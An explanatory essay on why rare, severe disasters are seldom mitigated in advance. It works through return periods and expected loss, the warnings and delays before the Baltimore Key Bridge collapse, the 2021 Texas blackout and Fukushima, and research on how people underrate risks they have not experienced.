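# Why rare disasters are seldom prevented until one happens, and how the cost of mitigation matters

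## What is a low-probability, high-severity disaster, and what does delay look like?

A low-probability, high-severity disaster is an event that is unlikely in any one year but does very large damage if it happens. Examples include great earthquakes, dam failures, nationwide blackouts and severe pandemics. Many such disasters struck after experts had described the danger in writing and engineers knew of a remedy. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) found that the bridge's risk had been almost 30 times the accepted threshold, based on a calculation that highway officials had urged bridge owners to make since 1991. Psychology, politics and economics all bear on why people so often wait for a disaster before acting, and on whether waiting is always a mistake.

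The United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), a glossary that government experts agreed on, defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community that results when a hazardous event hits exposed and vulnerable people and buildings. By this definition, an earthquake under an empty desert is not a disaster. Rousseau made much the same point about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 when he wrote that nature had not built the city's tall and crowded houses. People can reduce the loss beforehand because its size depends partly on what they build and where.

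Mitigation is anything people do before an event to make it less likely or less damaging. The United Nations uses the word more narrowly, for lessening an event's harmful effects, and defines prevention and preparedness separately. In climate policy, it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Relief is the help people receive after an event, such as rescue, shelter and cash for rebuilding. When a government rebuilds a wrecked town to a higher standard than before, the spending is both relief and mitigation, because it repairs the damage from one disaster and should limit the damage from the next.

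Hardening is mitigation that makes existing infrastructure physically able to withstand an event. The closest entry in the UN glossary is "retrofitting", with examples such as bracing walls, tying roofs down with steel and fitting shutters to windows. A new dam, a building code, a ban on houses in a flood plain and a warning siren are mitigation but not hardening. Hardening has to be paid for now, even though the infrastructure appears to work well, while a code for new buildings spreads its cost over decades but does not strengthen old ones.

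Mitigation rarely removes a risk entirely, so somebody has to decide how much of it to tolerate.

### Annual probability and return period

An event's annual probability is its chance of happening in any one year. Its return period is the inverse, so a flood with an annual probability of 1% has a return period of 100 years and is called a "100-year flood". The name wrongly suggests that a century will pass before the next one. The US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that 1,000 years of river records should contain about ten such floods, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, "10-year" floods came 4 to 28 years apart over a 98-year period.

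For someone with a term of office to serve or a mortgage to pay, the useful number is the chance of at least one event over a stretch of years. If *p* is the annual probability, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one event is whatever is left:

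1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the annual probability *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4% (1 − 0.99^4) during a four-year term of office, 26% during a 30-year mortgage, and 63% over a century. More than a third of centuries would therefore pass without a 100-year event.

| Annual probability | Return period | Chance in 4 years | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
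| 10% | 10 years | 34% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 years | 4% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 0.8% | 6% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |

The formula works for places as well as years. If a hundred cities each face an independent 1% risk of disaster this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will be struck. A national government can therefore face such disasters almost routinely, even though very few mayors will see one while in office.

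Some governments publish their estimates. Britain's National Risk Register scores 95 risks for impact, from minor to catastrophic, and for likelihood. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the likelihood score is the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as catastrophic with a low likelihood. It also rates a pandemic from a pathogen not yet known as catastrophic, but with a likelihood of 5–25%, which it labels high. That works out to an annual probability of roughly 1% to 5.6%. So even a "high" likelihood can mean an event that doesn't happen in at least 94 years out of 100, although most people would live through one. The register uses "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which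 leave out highly unlikely extremes, so it excludes the very rarest and largest disasters.

The probability *p* is uncertain and changes over time, although all these figures treat it as known and fixed. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS estimated with 90% confidence that the 100-year flood would carry between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet of water per second, a difference of more than two feet in the height of the river. New pavement, new dams and a changing climate also shift the odds, so what was once a 100-year flood may now come more or less often. The 1% threshold is a convention that the US government chose in the 1960s as the basis for federal flood insurance, because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

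### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. In a hypothetical port town, a storm surge has a 1% chance of striking each year and would do $2 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. A sea wall that would stop the surge completely costs $10 million a year, including construction and upkeep, so on average it saves the town a net $10 million a year.

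The wall is worth its cost on average, but in 99 years out of 100 the town pays its $10 million and sees no benefit. Over a four-year term, a mayor who builds the wall spends $40 million, with a 96% chance that no surge comes to justify it. If the mayor defers the wall, there is the same 96% chance that no harm is done, and the $40 million can be spent on something else. Over 30 years the wall costs $300 million and prevents $600 million of damage on average, yet there is still a 74% chance that no surge comes and the spending looks wasted.

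Whether the wall is worth building depends heavily on its cost and the probability of a surge. If the wall costs $30 million a year, the town loses by building it. If the wall costs $10 million a year but the true annual probability is 0.4% rather than 1%, the expected loss drops to $8 million and the town again loses by building, at least on this measure. The town's own history is unlikely to settle which probability is right, because fifty years without a surge have a 61% chance of occurring if the risk is 1% a year and an 82% chance if it is 0.4%.

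A town that a single disaster could ruin also has a reason to pay more than the expected loss. The calculation treats one loss of $2 billion as equal to losses of $20 million a year for a century, but the single loss would be worse for that town. People who buy fire insurance make the same judgement, since premiums on average exceed payouts. Economists usually express the comparison as a benefit-cost ratio. They discount avoided losses that lie far in the future, then divide the total expected losses avoided by the cost of the mitigation.

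### The usual sequence

Delay tends to follow the same stages. Engineers or scientists warn of a danger, and someone works out a remedy and its cost. The responsible owner, agency or legislature then puts off the remedy by refusing it, ordering another study or leaving it out of the budget. After the disaster happens, an inquiry collects the old warnings, and a new rule requires something close to what they recommended.

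A triggering event is a disaster or accident after which people act on a known risk. Political scientists call it a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Thomas Birkland's later, stricter definition, under which the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment. One of the paper's examples is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

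The last stages of the sequence do not always follow. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have much effect, and DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to mobilise enough people to change what governments work on. They also argue that COVID-19 does not fit the definition, because it was not sudden, surprising to experts or confined to one place. It still took over the agendas of Congress and the press, but by early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues saw little robust learning that would help against similar hazards. The sequence probably describes earthquakes and collapses better than slow disasters.

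A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, such as a storm surge that stops a few inches below the top of a quay. People can take it as another warning or as reassurance that the quay is high enough.

National budgets follow a similar pattern. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the UN office for disaster risk reduction (UNISDR), describes the political importance of disaster risk management in most countries as "transient". The ministries and agencies responsible have strong support and money when a large disaster threatens development, but before and after it they are often marginal within government. Many depend on emergency funds that governments refill only when a large disaster occurs. Exceptions include the Philippines, which allocates a percentage by law, Japan, which uses budgetary policy, and Mexico, which has earmarked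 funds.

Inquiries can make the sequence of warning, delay and disaster look more common than it is, because they start from a disaster and work back to the warnings. Nobody holds an inquiry into a dam that stood because its owner had strengthened it ten years earlier, and few people go back to warnings about events that never happened. A list of famous disasters will therefore show delay nearly every time, however often societies act early.

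### Three reasons for deferral

Suppose the port town did not build its wall, and the surge came. One explanation is that the town misjudged the risk. Officials may have assumed a "100-year surge" would not come in their lifetimes, or the danger may have felt unreal because nobody alive remembered the last one. If so, we would expect better information or a vivid reminder to change decisions. We would also expect householders who would bear the loss themselves to neglect protecting their own homes.

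Or the mayor understood the numbers but had no incentive to act on them. The $40 million would have come out of this term's budget, while the benefit would most likely have gone to a successor, and national relief might have covered much of the damage. Leaflets about storm surges do little for a town in this position, but changing who pays or who takes the blame might help a good deal. Officials who knew of the danger and still put off the remedy would be evidence for this explanation.

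The remaining possibility is that the wall was not worth its cost. At $30 million a year, deferring it was reasonable, even if the surge arrived the following winter. This is hard to accept after a disaster, when the damage is visible and the warning is in every newspaper, so the calculation has to use only what people knew beforehand.

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls such disasters "predictable surprises". The Harvard Gazette's *missed opportunities* (2014) attributes them to a mix of cognitive, organisational and political causes, and gives as examples the failures of US airline security before September 11 and of the New Orleans levees in Hurricane Katrina. The cognitive causes are misjudgements of risk, and the other two are mostly matters of incentive. The list omits cases where the remedy costs more than it is worth, and ignoring that possibility makes every disaster with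 a recorded warning look like a failure.

Real cases will often mix these explanations. Bazerman asks, "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?", and thinks the answer often lies somewhere between the two. A mayor with no incentive to build a sea wall also has no incentive to commission a study of storm surges, and so may be sincerely unaware of the danger.

Two claims about delay can be tested. The first is that societies usually leave a foreseen risk with a known remedy alone until a triggering event. This would be wrong if early action proved common once averted disasters were counted. The second is that delay depends on cost, so societies adopt cheaper remedies sooner. "Cheaper" can mean fewer dollars, a lower price relative to the expected loss, or a smaller burden on the official who has to approve the spending, and a remedy can be cheaper by one measure but not by another. If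 the port town deferred its wall because $30 million a year was too much for what the wall would save, cutting the price to $10 million should get it built. But a remedy costing only $1 million could be delayed just as long if the mayor had no reason to care about a surge after the next election.

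## What was known before the Baltimore bridge collapse, the Texas blackout and Fukushima?

Before the Texas blackout, investigators had already recommended the remedy after two earlier freezes. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had an estimate of the tsunami's height in its files before the disaster. In Baltimore, a method for measuring the danger had existed for 33 years, but the bridge's owner never used it.

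### Baltimore

On May 9, 1980, a bulk carrier caught in a sudden storm struck a pier of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge near Tampa, Florida. About 1,300 feet of roadway fell into the bay, and 35 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked for national standards on protecting bridge piers from ships. According to the NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), eleven states and the Federal Highway Administration sponsored the research that followed. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes bridge standards, published a way to calculate the risk that ships pose to a bridge.

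The calculation gives a bridge's annual frequency of collapse (AF), meaning the probability that a ship brings it down in a given year:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that an off-course ship hits a pier, and PC the probability that the impact makes the bridge collapse. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier, such as an island. Engineers calculate this for each pier and each class of ship, then add the results.

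AASHTO's threshold for a "critical" bridge is an annual collapse probability of 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years, and the threshold for an ordinary bridge is ten times higher. After the disaster, the NTSB ran the calculation for the Key Bridge, which counted as critical, and got 0.002921. That is 29 times the threshold, but only about one chance in 342 each year. A governor serving a four-year term had a nearly 99% chance of seeing no collapse. Ships passed under the bridge 3,775 times in 2023, so the risk from any one passage was about one in 1.3 million. Even if traffic had always been at its recent level, the chance of a collapse during the bridge's 47 years would have been only 13%.

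Maryland had several chances to notice the danger. A few months after the Sunshine Skyway fell, a container ship called the *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering and hit the same pier that the *Dali* would hit in 2024. The pier's fender, a crushable barrier of concrete and timber, stopped the ship. The bridge's owner repaired the minor damage and rebuilt the fender to its original design. This near miss could easily have reassured people because the fender had worked, but the *Dali* was about ten times as heavy as the *Blue Nagoya*.

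The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) also describes a harbour committee that began discussing larger ships and vulnerable infrastructure in 2006. Its members included representatives of the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge. The subject appeared in the minutes for several years, but no action followed. Maryland's highway administration helped develop the 2009 edition of AASHTO's guide, which repeated the advice to assess older bridges. Neither AASHTO nor the federal government could compel owners to follow that advice, and federal rules covered only new bridges.

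It would have been cheap to study how vulnerable the Baltimore bridge was to a ship collision. After the collapse, the Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) paid consultants $600,000 to study the protection of its other big crossing, the Chesapeake Bay Bridge. Protecting a bridge costs far more. The authority values the Bay Bridge project at about $177 million. At the Delaware Memorial Bridge, studies in 2019 led to a plan for eight "dolphins", 80-foot-wide steel cylinders filled with rock that stand in the water and stop or deflect a ship. The NTSB puts their cost at $90 million to $100 million and warns that costs at one bridge do not apply directly to another.

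Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3–5.2 billion, or 24 to 58 times as much as either protection project, but that ratio doesn't account for the probability of a collapse. Multiplying the replacement cost by the annual probability gives an expected loss of about $13–15 million a year. Avoiding that loss for thirty years is worth roughly $250–300 million today at a discount rate of 3%, and $155–190 million at 7%. The benefits of a $100 million set of dolphins exceed its cost at either rate, while a $177 million project is worthwhile at 3% and roughly breaks even at 7%.

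These figures exclude the six deaths, the 11 weeks before the main shipping channel fully reopened, and the detours for 34,000 vehicles a day until about 2030. They also assume that the protection would have stopped every ship, and they treat the new bridge as worth no more than the old one. Protection was probably worth buying, but by a much smaller margin than the rebuilding bill suggests.

The bridge's owner, a toll agency, would have had to pay for protection itself or persuade somebody else to pay. But Higgins (2025), a local journalist, reported that federal funding covers the full cost of rebuilding.

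On March 26, 2024, a badly seated wire caused a blackout on the *Dali*, and the ship lost propulsion and steering close to the bridge. The pier it hit stood only 200 feet from the edge of the shipping channel. Police cleared traffic about 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the road crew.

The Maryland Transportation Authority maintains that the collapse was "the sole fault" of the ship and the gross negligence of its owners and operators, and that the bridge complied with its federal permits. The NTSB identified the ship's loss of power as the probable cause of the impact, but it also found that the bridge's lack of protection contributed to the collapse, and that Maryland could have put countermeasures in place if it had run the calculation. Both can be right, because a bridge's owner can expect that some ship will eventually lose control, even if the ship's owner is wholly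 to blame when one does. Large ships hit 40 of 176 American bridges over their routes between 2002 and 2023, and most bridge strikes in the Coast Guard's data did not involve failures of power, propulsion or steering.

In March 2025 the NTSB told the owners of 68 other bridges to run the calculation. It had started with 72 older bridges on busy shipping routes. Only four had been assessed recently, 34 years after AASHTO first recommended it, and the NTSB removed those four because their owners were already reducing the risk or about to. This is better evidence of delay than any single collapse, because the investigators picked the bridges by age and traffic, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

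By late November 2025, the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* listed 14 bridges above the threshold, 22 below it and 32 still under calculation. Those above included both spans of the Bay Bridge and Philadelphia's Benjamin Franklin Bridge. The rebuilt Sunshine Skyway, which has islands and dolphins around its piers, was below. Michigan's Mackinac Bridge was also found to be below the threshold in July 2026, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). So most of the owners with results had neglected a check that showed no further action was needed, though they could not have known that without doing it.

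The calculation is still voluntary for older bridges. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require it and offer grants for assessments and improvements, but the bill tracker congress.wiki shows no progress since it was introduced. In September 2026 the Coast Guard completed its own review of the danger from larger ships. Ports across the country remain vulnerable to a similar disaster, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* (2026).

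### Texas

Most of Texas has its own electricity grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. The grid has few connections to other states, so it can import little power in an emergency. In December 1989, severe cold disabled so many power plants that the grid's operators had to cut off customers in rotation. The state's Public Utility Commission investigated and recommended that plant owners winterize their equipment.

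Much of this work is mundane. Power plants rely on thin, water-filled tubes that carry pressure to their sensors. If a tube freezes, the sensor gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down an otherwise working plant. Owners can prevent this with insulation, electric heating cable and windbreaks. Northern plants sit inside heated buildings, but many plants in Texas stand in the open because the summers are hot.

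Cold weather returned in February 2011. More than 200 generating units in ERCOT's territory failed, lost output or could not start, and 3.2 million customers lost power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, jointly found that the 1989 recommendations had not been mandatory, that owners had let the work lapse, and that many of the plants that failed in 1989 had failed again. They again recommended winterization. The Texas legislature told the utility commission to review plant owners' preparations for extreme weather, but it did not require plants to meet a minimum standard.

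The best-known estimate of what winterizing would cost came from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, two months after the 2021 blackout. In *Cost of Texas' 2021 Deep Freeze Justifies Weatherization* (2021), Golding, Kumar and Mertens put the cost for the state's gas-fired power plants at no more than about $95 million. Gas wells also freeze, because water comes up with the gas. Protecting them would cost $20,000 to $50,000 a well, or about $85–200 million a year.

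By one estimate, the electricity that Texas customers went without in 2021 was worth $4.3 billion. If such a blackout happened once every ten years, the expected loss would be $430 million a year, well above the cost of winterizing the wells. If it happened once every thirty years, the expected loss would be about $143 million a year, and winterizing would be a close call. But the $4.3 billion covers only the lost electricity. With burst pipes, ruined property and lost business included, the damage came to somewhere between $80 billion and $130 billion, which would justify the cost of winterization even if such a blackout happened only once a century.

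Plant owners would have paid for winterizing first and tried to recover the money through the price of power. They had some reason to do it, because Texas pays generators for the electricity they sell, and the wholesale price in a shortage could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour at the time. A 100-megawatt plant that ran for three days at that price would take in about $65 million, far more than the cost of winterizing it, although fuel was also extremely expensive during the storm. Owners who had promised to sell power but failed to produce it had to buy replacement power at the same price, and some lost fortunes. But neither plant owners nor gas producers had to pay for the harm from cold houses and burst pipes.

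Severe cold arrived on February 14, 2021. By early the next morning, so many plants had failed that ERCOT ordered power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. ERCOT later said a complete collapse had been less than five minutes away. It could have left the state without power for weeks. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts, five times the amount in 2011. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The Texas health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing the number of deaths in Texas with the number normally expected.

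FERC and NERC investigated again and found that, across Texas and its neighbours, frozen equipment caused 44% of the generating failures and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31%. Of the units that failed because of freezing, 81% did so at temperatures above the minimum their owners said they could handle. The power cuts also made the gas shortage worse, because some utilities unknowingly cut off electricity to gas wells and processing plants that supplied the power stations.

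Cold-weather blackouts in Texas were less rare than the scale of the 2021 blackout suggests. ERCOT cut off customers because of cold three times in 32 years, in 1989, 2011 and 2021, and Houston was colder in 1989 than in 2021. A blackout as long as the one in 2021 is much less likely than a short one, but everyone in the industry had reason to know that Texas has hard freezes.

This time the legislature made it compulsory for power plants and critical gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather. The law, passed in June 2021, set fines of up to $1 million a day. State regulators wrote detailed rules over the following year, and ERCOT began to inspect plants. NERC's first mandatory standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

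ERCOT got through the freezes of December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering power cuts, even though winter demand set a record of about 80,500 megawatts in February 2025. Utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut off customers during the December 2022 freeze. ERCOT's record is encouraging, but none of these freezes kept the whole state as cold for as long as in 2021. Texas had also added large amounts of battery storage and solar power, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from winterization.

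### Fukushima

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 that produces an unusually large tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or roughly one such earthquake every 500 years.

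The main reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had cut a 35-metre bluff down to that height in the 1960s, which put the foundations on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling. TEPCO later relied on a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that gave a maximum tsunami height of less than 6 metres.

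In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied the official assessment to the plant and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. In June they presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, along with an estimate that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years. On July 31 he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further before the company built anything. TEPCO didn't give the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator until March 7, 2011.

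There were scientific reasons to doubt the assessment. The government's experts had rated their confidence in parts of it as low, and seismologists disagreed about whether an earthquake known from one part of the trench could happen in another. But TEPCO had other reasons to wait. An earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and pushed the company into its first annual loss in decades. In 2012 TEPCO's reform committee acknowledged that staff had feared new safety measures would lead to lawsuits, public anxiety and pressure to close plants.

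The tsunami arrived on March 11, 2011, four days after the regulator received the estimate, and reached about 15 metres around the main reactor buildings. It flooded the emergency generators and switchgear. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The government's estimate of the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning had reached 23.4 trillion yen by the end of 2023.

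If a tsunami on that scale had an annual probability of 0.2%, its expected cost was nearly 50 billion yen a year, and a seawall would have paid for itself within a few years. Even for an executive who gave the assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the expected cost would have been nearly 5 billion yen a year, and the wall would have paid for itself in a decade or two. This calculation overstates the case for the wall, because it uses a disaster cost that nobody knew in 2008 and assumes that every earthquake in that stretch would have flooded the plant. It also assumes that the wall would have worked.

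In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, reasoning that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The earthquake was magnitude 9, far stronger than the assessment had described, and the tsunami struck from a different direction. A dissenting judge argued that the regulator should also have required watertight buildings. Sealing doors and moving some generators and batteries uphill would have cost much less than a wall and did not depend on predicting the wave exactly.

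The courts have disagreed on whether the tsunami was foreseeable:

| Ruling | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did former executives owe the company damages? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen from four of them. The 2002 assessment was credible, and they should have acted on it. |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were two former executives guilty of criminal negligence? | No. They could not have foreseen such a tsunami on the evidence they had. |
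| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Should the 2022 award of damages stand? | No. The assessment was not a strong enough basis for requiring them to halt the plant. |

The courts disagreed partly about the remedy. The district court thought the executives could have ordered waterproofing, which modest evidence would justify. The judges who cleared the executives asked whether the evidence was strong enough to require shutting the plant until the work was finished. A shutdown would have cost TEPCO far more, so they demanded more certainty. Neither the acquittals nor the reversal of the award shows that the cheaper measures were unreasonable.

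The tsunami reached about 13 metres at Onagawa, a nuclear plant about 120 kilometres up the coast from Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the epicentre. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above sea level, although early estimates suggested a wave of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, had pressed for the higher ground because he knew of a great tsunami that struck the region in 869. The earthquake lowered the site by a metre, but the reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant.

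Hirai had one large advantage over Muto, because he was choosing a height for a plant that did not yet exist, while Muto would have had to spend money on one that had been running for decades. The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant, south of Fukushima, was in a position closer to Muto's. After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the owner raised the wall around the pumps that cooled the plant's emergency generators. The 2011 tsunami flooded one of the three pumps, where the work was unfinished, and the other two kept running.

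Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. New rules in 2013 required existing plants to meet current safety standards, including a site-specific tsunami standard, before restarting.

### How the three reasons fit

Baltimore looks most like a failure to notice. I found no evidence that Maryland officials saw the figure of one in 342 and accepted it. But they had the method, a near miss and years of committee discussion, and a $600,000 study would have given them the number. Nobody required them to do one. Their ignorance was probably sincere, but it was also convenient, because a bad result would have left them with a bill of $100 million or more.

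In Texas, plant owners' misplaced confidence in their equipment explains more than ignorance of the hazard does. Freezes had recurred and investigators had repeatedly described the same failures, yet many units froze at temperatures their owners thought safe. That confidence also helps explain why the prospect of selling power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour did not persuade more owners to prepare. Incentives matter more in explaining the actions of gas producers and regulators. The regulators had the authority to require preparation for cold weather, or could have asked for that authority, but they left preparation voluntary after two warnings.

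Of the three disasters, Fukushima best supports the view that incentives discourage prevention. The executives had an estimate of the hazard, a way to reduce it and an idea of the cost, and the company later admitted that it had worried about what acting would imply. But the science was uncertain, and a company under less financial pressure might also have asked for another study. It would have had less excuse, though, for leaving the doors unsealed in the meantime.

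The remedy did not clearly cost more than it was worth in any of the three cases. The closest are Baltimore's pier protection, at the higher price and discount rate, and protecting Texas gas wells from freezing, if a bad freeze comes only once in thirty years and damage from burst pipes isn't counted. Price also doesn't explain the order in which people acted, since Maryland's calculation was the least expensive step in any of these cases and went undone the longest.

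## Why do people underrate disasters they have not experienced?

Many families do not protect their homes against flooding, even when protection is cheap. They bear much of the loss themselves if the house floods, so expecting somebody else to pay cannot be the only reason. This makes householders a better test of misjudgement than bridge owners or utilities.

### Learning the odds by watching

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a flood map that gives the odds, or from experience, such as living beside the river. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), tested whether both lead to the same choices. They gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The other half saw a button for each option, and each click showed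 them one random outcome from that option. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

One of the six problems resembles insurance. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse because it loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted when they had learned by clicking, and more when they had read the odds.

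Much of this underrating comes from small samples. The students stopped after a median of 15 clicks, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent clicks. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Relying on recent experience leads people to underrate rare events because those events have seldom happened lately.

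The "rare" outcomes in this experiment had odds of between 2.5% and 20%. Disasters are often rarer, and people cannot sample more years at will. Someone who watches a 1%-a-year risk for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing it happen. If a thousand people each watched a separate place for that long, about 740 would see nothing and might decide the risk was negligible. Another 224 or so would see one disaster and, from their own records, would estimate the risk at one in 30, more than three times the true figure. So experience leads most people to underestimate the risk and a minority to overestimate it, even if they all reason sensibly from what they have seen.

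Psychologists still disagree about whether small samples fully explain the description-experience gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when they almost eliminated sampling error. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the gap reversed once they controlled for biased samples. The dispute matters little for a hazard with a 1% chance of occurring each year, because nobody lives long enough to collect a good sample.

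Telling people the odds once may not be enough, either. People who know they face a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and can pay 1 to avoid it, tend to pay at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tend to gamble. A family that reads a flood map when it buys a house may likewise stop paying for protection after several dry years.

### Treating a small chance as zero

The economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues have argued since the 1970s that people apply a threshold to risks. According to Mankai, Marchand and Le (2023), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, people who judge a probability to be below their level of concern generally neglect the risk and take no precautions. Someone with a threshold of one in 50 would treat a 100-year flood as if it could not happen. This can be reasonable, because a household faces hundreds of small risks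 and would need a great deal of time to look into them all. But it means that a lower price may not persuade people to buy flood insurance. Someone who treats the chance of a flood as zero sees no value in a policy, whether it costs $500 a year or $250.

Americans' purchases of flood insurance fit this description fairly well. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked more than 70 million federal policies to houses and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states. In high-risk flood zones, the average premium was only about two-thirds of what the homeowner could expect to receive in claims. In standard economic theory, anyone who dislikes risk should buy insurance at that price. Yet more than 40% of homeowners there had no flood insurance, although the law supposedly requires it of those with federally backed mortgages. Wagner estimates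 that only about half would pay a premium equal to their expected claims.

Wagner considered other explanations, including lack of cash and the hope of a government bailout, and concluded that they probably mattered less than misjudgement of the risk. This is an inference by elimination, since insurance records do not show what homeowners believed. Homeowners seem to have known that raised houses were safer, while still undervaluing insurance overall. At a given price, demand was 25% lower for houses built under rules that required raised foundations, and those houses cost the insurer 31% less.

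Price had only a modest effect on how many people bought insurance. Congress ordered premium increases for some older houses in 2012 and 2014, and Wagner used these to estimate that a 10% rise reduced the number of policies by about 2.5%. If price cuts work the same way, a 10% discount would bring in about 2.5% more buyers. This is weak support for the claim that people adopt cheaper remedies sooner, and a government could spend a lot on discounts before most of the uninsured signed up.

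Surveys and experiments give less uniform results. Mankai and colleagues combined 38 studies of what people say they would pay to insure property or crops against losses with a probability of 5% or less. On average, people offered 87% of the expected loss, but the average was about 64% in surveys and about 146% in experiments. It also differed by country, at 45% in China and 159% in Germany. The overall average therefore describes few people well, and stated offers are weaker evidence than the actual purchases Wagner studied.

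People offered less when researchers did not tell them the probability. When researchers did tell them, people offered more relative to the expected loss as the probability got smaller, which is the opposite of what the threshold rule predicts. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, also told participants the odds and cost of a hurricane, and 63% then bought insurance in a way consistent with expected utility theory. In that theory, people weigh each outcome by its probability and by how much they would mind it. The threshold rule seems to describe people much better when they have only a vague sense that a risk is small than when they know its probability.

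Cai and Song compared the two kinds of learning outside the laboratory in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (2015). They had farmers play a game with simulated disasters, and take-up of real weather insurance rose by 46%. The game did not change the farmers' estimates of how likely a disaster was, so the simulated experience itself seems to have persuaded them. Telling farmers the actual probability also raised take-up strongly, and among those who received both, learning the probability had more effect than the game. But a person who had overestimated a risk may sensibly buy less cover after learning the true probability.

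### How long a flood stays in mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called "availability". A flood last spring is easier to recall than one in 1965, although both are about equally useful for judging how often the river floods.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how floods affect the number of people with flood insurance in the United States. He followed communities from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods large enough for the president to declare a disaster. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person in the communities it hit rose by 8%. The increase peaked at 9% a year later and then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. These percentages are relative to the existing number of policies. In a town where 20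 households in 100 had insurance, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 22, so most uninsured households stayed uninsured even after a flood in their community.

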